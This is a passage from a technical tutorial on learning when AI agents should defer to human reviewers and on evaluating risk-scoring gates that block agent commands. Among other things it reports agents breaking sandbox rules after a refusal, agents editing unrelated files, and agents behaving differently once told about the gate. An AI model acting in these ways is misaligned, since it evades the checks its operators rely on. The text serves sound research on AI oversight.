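If the right answer is known, as with an invoice that an auditor has checked, the operator can also ask people about old cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this without asking every expert about every case. The method keeps a set of candidate deferral rules that fit the answers so far. For each case, it picks one expert at random. It is more likely to ask that expert if the candidate rules disagree strongly about whether to send them the case, and it doesn't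 ask if all the rules agree.

The method weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of obtaining it. After each round, it drops the candidate rules that fit clearly worse than the best candidate. DeSalvo and colleagues prove that the best rule probably remains among the candidates and that the final rule's training loss approaches the best rule's as the number of cases grows.

In experiments on classification data, the method matched the accuracy of asking every expert about every case while using less than 40% of the queries. In theory, it can save much more if some candidate rule fits perfectly. The number of queries then grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases need only about twice as many queries. This result also assumes that, for each case, at least one expert would make no mistake and charge nothing.

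The method suits the invoice agent better than the refund agent because an operator can check a bookkeeper's answer about an old invoice but can't check a reviewer's answer about an old refund.

### Choosing a rule without rewarding lucky guesses

Operators usually train several models and keep the one that does best on cases held out from training. But the held-out cases come from the same log and lack the same kinds of outcomes. Suppose the shop tests two models of the agent's error rate on executed refunds.

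| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error rate in the low-risk band (true rate 2%) | 2% | 4% |
| Predicted error rate in the high-risk band (true rate 20%) | 10% | 20% |
| Squared error of the predicted rates, summed over 7,800 executed refunds | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The same sum, weighted to represent all 10,000 refunds | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Rule that follows from the predictions | Execute everything | Defer the high-risk refunds |

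Without weights, the shop would pick Model A because high-risk refunds make up less than 3% of the executed ones. Model A would then lead it to stop deferring. Weighting corrects this, but comparing the rules by their estimated losses is better still, because a model can predict poorly where the decision is obvious and still produce the right rule. Gao and colleagues use their weighted objective this way for a system that sends unfamiliar cases to humans. They choose the threshold for unfamiliarity by estimating which one would give the team the highest reward.

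Holding out data doesn't remove the bias from hidden information. If supervisors who read the messages decide which refunds run, the held-out cases are as misleading as the training cases. An operator who can randomise only a few hundred cases should therefore keep some of them for validation.

Training can also fit the rule to chance errors in the estimates. Suppose the 2,000 high-risk refunds come from 20 postcodes with 100 refunds each, and the postcode has no effect on the agent's error rate. The shop has executed ten randomly chosen refunds from each postcode. In about seven or eight postcodes, the agent will by chance make at most one error in those ten refunds, so its error rate there will appear to be at most 10%, below the 14% at which reviews stop being worthwhile.

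A learner that has the postcode would execute all the high-risk refunds from those places. Even given the reviewers' exact error rate, it would estimate that this change avoids the equivalent of about 52 errors. In reality, the agent still errs 20% of the time there, and the new rule would leave the shop with the equivalent of about 45 more errors.

The objective of Gao and colleagues allows an even stranger mistake. Suppose humans approve half of all requests at random, and every request earns a reward of 1 whether or not it is approved. For an agent that always approves, the objective doubles the reward on requests the humans approved and counts zero for the rest. If deferring to humans carries no penalty, a flexible enough deferral rule can assign the approved requests to the agent and the others to humans. The estimated average reward is then 1.5, although no system can average more than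 1.

Swaminathan and Joachims's remedy, as Gao and colleagues describe it, is to add a penalty for the variance of the estimate. This keeps the trained rule close to the choices in the log. A simpler version uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the agent's error rate. Ten executions without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of 26%, so the shop would continue to defer refunds from that postcode.

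A second log would also expose the mistake, since a postcode that was lucky once is no more likely to be lucky again. But if the shop compares many rules on the second log, it will again tend to choose a lucky one. Suppose 20 rules are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent standard error of 19 errors. The rule with the best estimate will seem about 35 errors better than it is, which is more than the 32 errors the shop could save by replacing its logging rule with the best possible rule. The shop should compare only a few rules and set aside some randomised cases to test the chosen rule once.

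## Updating the rule while it decides which labels arrive

Training on a finished log ends before the new rule goes into use. An operator can also keep updating the rule while it is in use, so that it improves as outcomes arrive. But the rule's choices then determine which outcomes the operator sees, and an early mistake can keep the operator from getting the labels that would have corrected it.

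### How a rule cuts off its own evidence

The operator of the invoice agent learns whether a proposed entry was right only when the rule defers the invoice and the bookkeeper does it from scratch. Suppose the bookkeeper is always right and deferring an invoice costs a quarter as much as a wrong entry. Executing is then better than deferring if the agent is right more than 75% of the time. The agent is right on 70% of invoices from foreign suppliers, so the best rule defers them all.

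A rule set without this information might defer the first three such invoices and then execute whenever the agent's average so far is above 75%. The agent gets all three right with probability 0.7³ = 0.34. The rule then executes every later invoice and no more labels arrive, so the average stays at 100% however many entries are wrong. The expected loss per invoice is 0.30 wrong entries for executing and the equivalent of 0.25 for deferring, so over 100,000 invoices executing adds a loss equivalent to 5,000 wrong entries.

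Even after a less lucky start, the rule often stops deferring later, because it recalculates the average after every label. Once the average rises above 75%, no more labels arrive to correct it, even if it is too high. Counting these later stops, the chance that the rule eventually stops deferring is 78%. Early labels that make the agent look worse than it is do much less damage, because the rule keeps deferring and the new labels correct the average.

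When labels come only from execution, underestimates of the agent's accuracy persist instead. Suppose the file-deleting agent is right on 90% of the deletions it proposes, and executing is again the better choice when accuracy is above 75%. The rule executes the first three deletions, then continues as long as at least 75% of the executed deletions have been correct. With probability 0.27, at least one of the first three is wrong, which puts the observed accuracy at 67% or lower. The rule then blocks every later deletion, so no new successes can raise the observed accuracy.

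The refund shop can fall into both traps, because it learns about the agent only by executing and about reviewers only by deferring.

### Apple tasting

The theory of this problem began with Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's 1992 paper *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In its model, a learner gets apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Tasting corresponds to executing for the file-deleting agent and to deferring for the invoice agent.

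Their main result converts a learner that needs to see every label into one that manages with the labels of tasted apples. Suppose the original learner tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

M₊ + 2 · √(T · M₋)

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. The learner notices at once when it tastes a rotten apple, but it discovers that it is wrongly discarding a kind of apple only by sometimes tasting apples it would otherwise discard. If it tastes each of those apples with probability p, it makes up to p · T unnecessary tastings, and each of the M₋ mistakes happens about 1/p times before a tasting reveals it. The sum p · T + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋). With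 10,000 apples and M₊ = M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and the bound is 404 mistakes instead of 8.

Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes depends on whether dangerous or safe cases are rare. If exactly one type of file is dangerous to delete and the learner doesn't know which, it can execute every deletion until its first mistake and make no others. If exactly one type is safe, the learner has to keep trying dangerous deletions to find it, and the expected number of mistakes grows like √T. When some rule in the learner's set fits every label, the lowest achievable number of mistakes is either constant or grows in proportion to √T or to T. When the labels are noisy and the set is not too complex, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the set grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

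Learning does not require random tasting. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a learner that makes no random choices and has a mistake bound proportional to √(L · T · log T), where L measures the complexity of the set of rules. Such a learner's log is much harder to reuse, though, because every propensity in it is 0 or 1.

An operator with a backlog of old files can also choose the order to consider them in. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) finds that this choice adds a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

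### A threshold that tightens as labels accumulate

Apple-tasting bounds cover the worst possible sequence of cases. Wei instead works out the best rule for a simple average case, in which all applicants look alike and each succeeds with the same unknown probability. Accepting an applicant gains 1 − c after a success and loses c after a failure, while rejecting gains nothing and reveals nothing. Let n be the number of outcomes so far (including a few imaginary ones that express the starting belief), p̂ the share of successes, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later cases count less. The value of continuing optimally is

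V(n, p̂) = max{ 0, p̂ − c + γ · [ p̂ · V(after a success) + (1 − p̂) · V(after a failure) ] }

The rule accepts as long as the second expression is positive. The first part of that expression, p̂ − c, is the expected gain from the next case. The part in square brackets includes the value of learning from that case, so accepting can be right even when p̂ is below c. Each further outcome changes p̂ less than the one before, which lowers the value of learning. Wei proves that the acceptance threshold starts below c and never falls as outcomes accumulate.

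The lenient start can prevent many errors. Suppose half of all new versions of the file-deleting agent are right 90% of the time and half are right 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so a rule that considered only the next deletion would never execute any. Running 20 deletions is about one error worse than blocking them, but it almost always shows which version the operator has. Knowing the version saves about 70 errors on average over the next 1,000 deletions.

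When future cases are discounted, the best rule sometimes rejects everyone after a run of failures, even though the true success rate is above c. This is the second trap, but here it is optimal because the future gains count for too little to justify more tests. Wei proves that if all cases count equally over an unlimited future, the best rule keeps a positive probability of acceptance whatever the past outcomes. An operator who expects to use a rule for years therefore has more reason to keep testing than one who will replace it next month.

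*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that when there are a limited number of case types, the best policy runs one such rule for each type. If the refund shop learned only from executed refunds, it could run one for each risk band.

### When only deferral brings a label

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study the reverse case, where the true label arrives only when the learner abstains, as with the invoice agent. They compare the learner with the best of N candidate rules in hindsight, which is the one that abstains least among those that make no mistakes.

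The method keeps every candidate that has made no observed mistakes. If the remaining candidates agree on a case, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree, then with probability p it abstains, observes the label and discards the candidates that were wrong. With probability 1 − p, it gives the answer of one of the candidates.

The random abstentions add at most about p · T reviews. A faulty candidate makes about 1/p mistakes before one of these reviews exposes it, so there are at most about N/p mistakes in total. Setting p = √(N/T) makes both bounds about √(N · T). More generally, Gangrade and colleagues prove that for any method whose mistakes grow like T^μ, extra abstentions must grow at least like T^(1−μ).

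With 10 candidates and 100,000 invoices, p is 1%, and this rough count gives 1,000 extra reviews and at most about 1,000 mistakes. The formal guarantee is much weaker, allowing nearly 54,000 mistakes at 95% confidence. That is too loose to be much use for budgeting, though it describes how the number of mistakes grows.

An error-free rule is also a poor benchmark for agents. If an agent gets 2% of low-risk cases wrong and nothing in the log distinguishes them, the only error-free rule defers every low-risk case. A useful method has to weigh errors against the burden of review.

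### KL-PBD step by step

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, do this with an algorithm called KL-PBD. It decides whether to accept a language model's answer or pass the question to an expert, and labels come only from completed expert reviews. For each question it takes the following steps:

1. The model writes 20 answers. The most common one becomes the proposal, and the number of answers that agree with it sets the confidence level. With an extra level for questions that produced no usable answer, there are 21 levels.
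2. KL-PBD adds the labels from reviews that experts have finished since the last question. For each level, it updates the number of labels n and the share of correct answers ĥ. Questions still waiting for an expert don't count.
3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy at each level. A level without labels has a bound of 0.
4. It calculates the accuracy above which accepting is cheaper than deferring. Without a queue, this is 1 minus the price of a review divided by the cost of an error. If experts have a backlog, one more review also delays others, so the threshold is lower.
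5. If the bound for the question's level is below the threshold, it defers. Otherwise it accepts the answer.

The bound is the lowest accuracy q that is still reasonably compatible with the labels, meaning the smallest q up to ĥ for which

n · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T

Here kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ · ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) · ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)) measures how poorly a true accuracy of q fits an observed share of ĥ. The right-hand side grows slowly with the planned number of cases T, because a misleading streak is more likely in a longer run.

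For T = 100,000 the right-hand side is 13.96. After n correct answers and no wrong ones, the bound is e^(−13.96/n). Three correct answers give a bound of about 1%, and ten give 25%. Without a queue, the bound passes 75% after 49 correct answers in a row. An agent that is right 70% of the time has about a 1 in 39 million chance of starting with such a streak, compared with 1 in 3 for the streak that caused the simple rule's error.

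Even trustworthy agents must be reviewed before they are trusted. The table shows roughly how many reviews they need if their observed average stays at their true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Reviews before the bound passes 75% | Cost compared with executing at once, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49 | 12 |
| 90% | 190 | 29 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 76% | 52,000 | 520 |

An agent whose accuracy is close to the threshold needs far more reviews, but each unnecessary review adds less regret. At 75.1%, even reviewing all 100,000 cases would add regret equivalent to only 100 errors. Saketos and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than K · log T/γ if the accuracy at each of K levels is at least γ away from the threshold, and no faster than √(K · T), up to logarithmic factors, however small the gaps are. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

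Pessimism usually makes a learner explore less, but it makes the invoice agent explore more, because a low estimate of the agent's accuracy leads to deferral, and deferral brings labels. A lower bound would make the file-deleting agent explore less, because a type of deletion with no recorded outcomes would have a bound of zero and would never run. Learning about that type requires an upper bound, which is less cautious because it lets new types run until their outcomes show that they are harmful.

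### What happened on real questions

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA), with answers from small Qwen models. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, plus a penalty for waiting. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions, in units of one wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version of the algorithm. The greedy version replaces the lower bound with the observed average. The last column gives the regret from treating the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right.

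| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

On the medical questions, trusting the raw score led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as using KL-PBD+. The score was nearly useless there because accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time.

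On the maths questions the score was more informative, and trusting it sometimes beat the standard KL-PBD. For a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trusting the score even beat KL-PBD+ on NuminaMath, with a regret of 102 compared with 115. With twice as many questions, the raw score's regret doubled and KL-PBD+ had the lower regret. An operator with a well-calibrated score and a short project may therefore gain little from online learning, but needs labels to find out whether the score is well calibrated.

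The greedy version's regret varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on NuminaMath, it ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, runs that deferred less had more regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95, as one would expect if early luck ended the reviews at some levels. An operator who tried the greedy version once might well get a good result and conclude that it was safe.

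Expensive reviews also slow learning. In a separate simulation of 50,000 cases in which an error cost 2, raising the cost of a review from 0.25 to 1 cut the share of deferred cases from 45% to 19% and increased regret from 146 to 432.

### Other feedback, other guarantees

Some operators set a limit on the error rate without assigning a monetary value to each error. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that can either pay for a test to learn whether a patient is ill or predict without testing. With probability at least 1 − δ, its algorithm keeps the share of wrong predictions below a limit α at every point. Over T patients, it needs only about √T more tests than a rule that already knows the true risks. It has to test nearly everyone early on, because a single mistake among the first 19 patients would exceed a 5% limit.

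The guarantee assumes that risk follows a logistic curve. As Baharav and colleagues scale that curve, every untested patient has at least a 27% chance of a wrong prediction. Limiting wrong predictions to 5% of all patients would therefore require testing at least 81% of them. Modelling an agent that is almost always right on routine cases would require a steeper curve than this one.

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to avoid all wrong answers. It represents each question as a point in space and assumes that the questions with a given answer fill a convex region. If a new question lies between earlier ones to which an expert gave the same answer, it must have that answer too. The algorithm calls the expert for every other question. Regret grows no faster than (log T)^d, where T is the number of questions and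 d is the number of dimensions. For 100,000 questions, this bound is about 12 in one dimension and 130 in two. In five dimensions it exceeds the number of questions, and text representations usually have hundreds of dimensions. The researchers therefore add a version that guesses outside the proven regions and makes some mistakes.

The refund shop's feedback is closer to that in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026). The learner there observes whether its chosen action was correct, including when it answers by itself, and the available experts and their reliability can change. With a small probability, the algorithm picks an action at random, and it weights outcomes by their propensities. Over T cases, its regret grows like T^(2/3), or like √T under an extra condition. For 100,000 cases, that is about 2,150 or 320, before constants.

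In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the learner sees the outcome in every case but sees the expert's answer only if it pays for it. The learner can still fall into the trap. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts the daily changes well but is always a few degrees too high. The forecasts are valuable once the learner can correct them, but they look poor while it is still learning the correction. If it stops buying them, it never finishes learning. Much like KL-PBD, the algorithm adds a bonus for experts whose corrected forecasts might still turn out to be good. Its regret grows like √T · log T.

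### Independence, perfect reviewers and stable models

KL-PBD's guarantee assumes that cases are independent, that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. Each of these assumptions can fail for an agent at work. They held in the experiments because Saketos and colleagues drew questions at random from a fixed dataset and used the known answers as the experts' reviews.

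Independence fails when similar cases arrive together. Suppose the invoice agent gets all of a supplier's invoices right for 70% of suppliers and all of them wrong for the rest. If 49 invoices from one new supplier arrive in a row, the chance that all are right is 70%, whereas it would be 1 in 39 million if outcomes were independent. If they are all right, the rule would start executing invoices from every supplier. Counting each supplier once would prevent this. For an agent that works in long episodes, the episode may be the right unit to count.

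Dependence is worse when an adversary picks cases to defeat the rule. Réveillard and colleagues point out that regret must then grow in proportion to the number of cases, even in one dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing questions near the boundary the learner has not yet located. A fraudster acts similarly by varying refund claims until one goes through.

Imperfect reviewers distort the estimate in a direction that depends on how they work. Suppose a bookkeeper does each invoice from scratch and gets 5% wrong, independently of the agent, and the two never make the same wrong entry. An agent that is right 78% of the time would match the bookkeeper in only 74% of cases, so the rule would never stop deferring. It should stop, because executing has an expected loss of 0.22 errors, while deferring has an expected loss of 0.30, made up of 0.25 for the review and 0.05 for the bookkeeper's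 mistakes.

A bookkeeper who sees the agent's entry first may simply accept it. If the agent is right 70% of the time and the bookkeeper catches half of its errors, the log will show 85% accuracy, and the rule will stop deferring after about 470 reviews. That is the right decision for reviews this poor, because they catch too few errors to justify their price. But the log understates the agent's error rate by half, so it doesn't show that careful reviews would have been worth paying for.

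The agent's accuracy changes when the provider updates the model or the operator changes its prompt or tools. KL-PBD cannot detect a decline at levels where it has stopped deferring. If an update lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the old labels still support execution and no new ones arrive. Clearing the record after each known change solves part of the problem, but by the earlier calculation, an agent that is still right 90% of the time would then need about 190 new reviews for each kind of case. Detecting unannounced changes requires some reviews to continue permanently.

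### Using the data later

A log from a learning rule must be analyzed more carefully than one from a fixed rule, because the number of labels depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the operator collects three labels for each kind of invoice, stops if the agent was right on all three, and otherwise collects 100 more. If the agent is right 70% of the time on every kind, the recorded accuracies will average about 80% across kinds, because about a third of the kinds will have only three labels and a recorded accuracy of 100%.

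Inverse-propensity weighting can correct for the rule's effect on which labels arrive if the rule made some choices at random. The analyst must weight each case using the propensity in force when it arrived. That propensity is known given everything that happened before, so it cancels just as it does with a fixed rule, and the estimate is still right on average. The propensities are easier to track if the rule updates weekly rather than after every case.

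KL-PBD chooses deterministically given the labels it has seen, so its log has the same gaps as a fixed threshold's log, except that the threshold moves.

A rule that explores less as it learns also makes later estimates less precise. If it cut the refund shop's random executions from 10% to 1% of high-risk refunds, the standard error of the estimated number of agent errors in that band would rise from 63 to 200.

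As with training on a finished log, the operator should set aside some randomised cases that the rule never trains on. If the share of these cases stays fixed, their propensities stay fixed too, though the rule learns somewhat more slowly.

### How much exploration to keep

The invoice agent shows how an operator might choose the share of cases to keep reviewing at random once training is over. Let ε be that share, T the number of invoices a year and g the cost of an unnecessary review. Suppose the agent's accuracy drops R times a year without warning, it takes m labels to notice, and each invoice executed in the meantime costs ℓ more than a deferred one. The yearly cost is about

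ε · T · g + R · m · ℓ / ε

The first term is the price of the random reviews, and the second is the damage before the operator notices a drop. The sum is smallest when

ε = √( R · m · ℓ / (T · g) )

Suppose there are 100,000 invoices a year and accuracy drops once a year, from 90% to 60%. Then g and ℓ are both 0.15 errors, and about 30 labels are enough to tell the two accuracies apart. The best share is 1.7%, and the operator would notice the drop after about 1,700 invoices. With four drops a year, the best share would be 3.5%. The inputs are guesses, but because the formula takes a square root, an error of a factor of four in one input changes the share by only a factor of two.

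The refund shop needs to execute some high-risk refunds and review some low-risk ones at random. Lowering these shares from the 10% and 5% in its original log to 2% and 1% would cut the cost of exploration from $2,000 to about $400 per 10,000 refunds, but the shop would then need 50,000 refunds instead of 10,000 to collect 200 random high-risk executions. It could use the lower shares while nothing changes and return to the higher ones for a few weeks after a model update.

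For actions that could do severe and permanent harm, only the random reviews should continue.

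## Replaying and rerunning multi-step agent episodes

In an episode with many steps, each action depends on what happened before it. Suppose the logging rule let the agent delete a folder at step 10, and a new rule would have refused. Under the new rule, the folder would still exist, and the agent would have read the refusal and probably proposed something else. The log from step 11 onwards therefore doesn't show what would have happened under the new rule. Weighting the logged episodes can correct for this if the logging rule randomised its decisions, but few long episodes remain usable.

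The operator could instead rerun the agent from the point of the change. The rerun will probably differ from the log even without the change, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for tracing an agent's failure to one of its steps, points out that resampling one step also resamples every random step after it. A single rerun may therefore end better than the logged episode by chance.

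Replaying the recorded results of the later steps doesn't work either. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a testing tool that runs some parts of an agent live and replays the other parts' recorded outputs in their original order. The tool reports an error if the agent calls a recorded part more or fewer times than in the recording, and an agent that retries after a refusal can easily make an extra call.

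### How far a logged episode remains valid

Zhao and colleagues' AGENT-RISK framework uses each logged episode only up to the first deviation, the first step where the old and new rules would choose differently. In their main experiments, an agent proposes commands in a sandbox, a monitor scores each command's risk, and a gate compares the score with a threshold. The gate used during logging let every command run. To evaluate a stricter gate, a program applies it to the recorded scores without rerunning the agent and sorts the episodes into three groups.

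| Group | What the new gate would have done | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Made the same choice at every step | The log |
| Stopped | Ended the episode at the first deviation | The log up to that step, and a declared value for the stop |
| Continuing | Refused a command and let the agent go on | Similar logged cases, reruns or bounds |

The harm rate under the new gate is the sum of the three groups' contributions:

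P(harm) = P(harm, agreeing) + P(harm, stopped) + P(harm, continuing)

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented four-step episode. Steps 0 to 3 have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would have allowed steps 0 and 1 and ended the episode at step 2. The log shows what would have happened up to that point, but three questions remain.

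1. What does the stop cost? No logged episode stopped, so the organisation has to declare a value. The researchers count a stopped episode as a failed task, keep any harm and cost from before the stop, and assume that no harm follows.
2. Did the stop prevent harm? If the agent did harm at step 1, the stop came too late. If it did harm at step 3, the stop would have prevented it. A log that records only whether an episode involved harm can't distinguish the two.
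3. What if the agent could try again? It might give up, find a safe way to finish or do harm by another route. The log contains no refusals, so it can only bound the result.

The declared value can greatly affect the harm rate. Replaying a log of 1,000 episodes gave a harm rate of 3.9% for this gate, and 1,000 live runs gave 3.0%, a difference within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance. But the gate stopped 372 of the logged episodes before any harm. If a fraction p of these led to harm later, perhaps because a user finished the job by hand, the rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% · p, which passes 10% when p exceeds about 16%. The live runs can't be used to estimate p, because they also ended at the stop.

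Under a deferral rule, a human takes over where the agent stops. The value to declare from that step onwards is the loss from the human's handling plus the cost of the review. Declaring that no harm follows assumes that reviewers are perfect. An operator who has sent some cases to reviewers at random can estimate the value instead of assuming it.

### When the agent changes along with the gate

Replay depends on two assumptions that can't be confirmed from a log. The first is that nothing except the gate changes, so the model, the tools, the software that runs them and the users all behave as they did during logging. A provider that updates a model without changing its name would break this assumption. The second is that the agent doesn't anticipate the gate, so it behaves as it did in the log until the gate first intervenes.

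Telling the agent about the gate can break the second assumption. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with and without announcing the gate in the agent's prompt. The gate stopped 153 episodes when the prompt didn't mention it and 181 when it did, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0). Replaying the unannounced log would therefore have underestimated how often an announced gate stops the agent. Harm occurred in ten episodes in each condition. The experiment can't distinguish a reaction to the gate from a reaction to any change in the prompt.

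Text in a prompt can have much larger effects. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) derived 15 rules from coding agents' past failures and loaded the relevant ones into Claude Code's context. The rules were only advice, because nothing blocked an action. On 100 new tasks, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing unrelated files, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. Each task contained a step designed to provoke such behaviour, so the effect on ordinary work is probably smaller. Still, an operator who enforced such rules and also showed them to the agent could not rely on the old log to predict the result.

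Replacing the agent's model can make every logged episode unusable for replay. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds of 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them. This is a strict test, because an agent reads its own earlier words at the next step, so even a reworded command may change what follows. But the result means the operator could not get the new model's harm rate from the old log and would have to run the new model from the start.

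### Recording when the harm happened

The answer to the toy episode's second question had a large effect on the harm rate that can be certified from a log. Zhao and colleagues replayed a stopping gate on 300 episodes and calculated a certified ceiling, the highest harm rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The ceiling was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step, with 12 episodes counted as harmful, and 15.9% when it recorded only whether the episode involved harm, with 37 counted as harmful.

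The other 25 episodes account for the difference. The gate would have stopped them, but without the timing the organisation can't tell whether it would have done so before the harm, and has to assume it would not. More episodes of the same kind would not close the gap between the two ceilings. If the proportions stayed the same, the ceilings would fall towards 4.0% and 12.3% as the log grew.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log may record two episodes identically only if they would count the same under the new rule. Harm before a stop counts differently from harm after it, so a log must distinguish the two, though it can omit any field the operator can recompute. In a simulated airline's booking system, for example, the agent's recorded calls fully determine the state of the database, so rerunning a checking program on those calls recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes. Timing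 also mattered less there, lowering the ceiling only from 51.1% to 48.7%.

### Why a looser gate is harder to evaluate

A log collected while every command ran contains everything that a stricter stopping gate would have allowed, but a log collected under a strict gate can be missing steps that a looser one would allow. Suppose the current gate has a threshold of 0.94 and the operator wants to raise it to 0.98. The log of the four-step episode would end at step 2, where the current gate stopped the command that scored 0.97. The new gate would run that command, but the log contains neither its effects nor the agent's next step.

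In an extreme example, a gate blocks every proposal, and the proposals do damage only when the agent is working from out-of-date information. If the log doesn't record when the information is out of date, it looks the same whether that happens 10% or 90% of the time, so the damage rate after opening the gate could be either. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting logs under the most permissive gate that is safe, though these logs still lack outcomes for the most dangerous commands.

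A permissive log is less of an advantage when the gate does something other than stop the episode. If a stricter gate lets the agent retry after a refusal, the episode continues with actions and results that the log doesn't contain. A stricter deferral rule hands more cases to humans, and the log is missing the results of those cases too.

### Rerunning only the episodes that remain open

Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates, which block a command and let the agent try again up to twice. They first logged 7,200 episodes in which every command ran. Harm meant running a command that broke the sandbox's rules, such as a ban on network access. Before every step with a fairly high risk score, the system saved the sandbox's state. This produced 16,456 saved states and took about three seconds each time. For each episode in which a gate would have blocked a command, the researchers restored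 the state saved before the first block, refused the command and let the agent continue.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one block | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Error from treating a refusal as a stop | 4.3 points too low | 6.5 points too low |
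| Error from ignoring the gate | 5.7 points too high | 17.9 points too high |

The result for Gate 2 combines three groups of episodes. In 4,271 episodes, the gate's decisions matched the log throughout, and 387 of these involved harm. In another 92, the gate first blocked at the last step, leaving the agent no chance to try again, and 23 of these had already involved harm. The remaining 2,837 episodes continued after the block, and 730 of them involved harm once the reruns were complete.

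(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8%

The 2,837 continuing episodes make the log's bounds wide. About 310 of them had already involved harm before the block. If the agent did no further harm in any of the 2,837, the total harm rate would be 10.0%, and if it did harm in all of them, the rate would be 45.1%. Treating a refusal as a stop gives the lower figure because it assumes the agent never does harm after a refusal. Ignoring the gate counts all the harm the gate would have prevented.

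The researchers decided in advance to approve a gate if the 95% bounds put its harm rate at 25% or less and its task success rate at 37% or more. They could not decide either case from the log alone, because both harm ranges include 25%. After the reruns, Gate 2 passed, with an upper bound of 16.6% on harm and a lower bound of 38.9% on success. Gate 1 failed because even its estimated harm rate was above 25%. The live runs led to the same decisions.

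Treating refusals as stops would have reversed both decisions if the organisation had taken the estimates at face value. Gate 1 would have seemed safe enough, while Gate 2's estimated success rate would have been only 33.4%, because this method counts a task as failed even if the agent would have finished it after a refusal. Ignoring the gate would have led the organisation to reject both gates. A third shortcut, skipping each blocked command but keeping the rest of the logged episode, led to the right decisions but overstated harm by 2.3 and 2.5 points.

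The reruns were accurate but may slightly underestimate harm. In these two comparisons and two others, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the rerun rate. All the differences were within the margins set in advance, and they would matter only for a gate close to the ceiling.

How many model calls the reruns save depends on whether the log already exists. The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, or 15% of the 204,875 calls in the live runs of both gates. Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards that a smaller live test, with about 2,200 episodes per gate, would have led to both decisions 90% of the time and taken twice as many calls as the reruns. But collecting the log had taken another 102,779 calls, and the smaller live test would have taken less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. Reruns therefore require fewer additional calls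 when the log comes from normal operation, and they keep users out of the experiment.

An organisation can also save fewer states, because a gate with a fixed threshold can first block only at a step whose score is higher than all the earlier ones. In the four-step episode, the state at step 3 is unnecessary because any threshold that blocks a score of 0.30 would already have blocked 0.97 at step 2. A state is also unnecessary if the outcome is already settled, for example because harm has occurred. With both exclusions, measuring harm would have required only 6,332 of the 16,456 states and 173 of the 441 gigabytes.

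Longer episodes leave more uncertainty for reruns to resolve. Zhao and colleagues took a separate log of 600 episodes and cut the episodes off after different numbers of steps. With one step, a retry gate matched the log in 77% of episodes, and the bounds on harm were 1.8% and 3.0%. With 40 steps, it matched the log in 57% of episodes, and the bounds widened to 4.3% and 47.3%.

### How restoration error limits a decision

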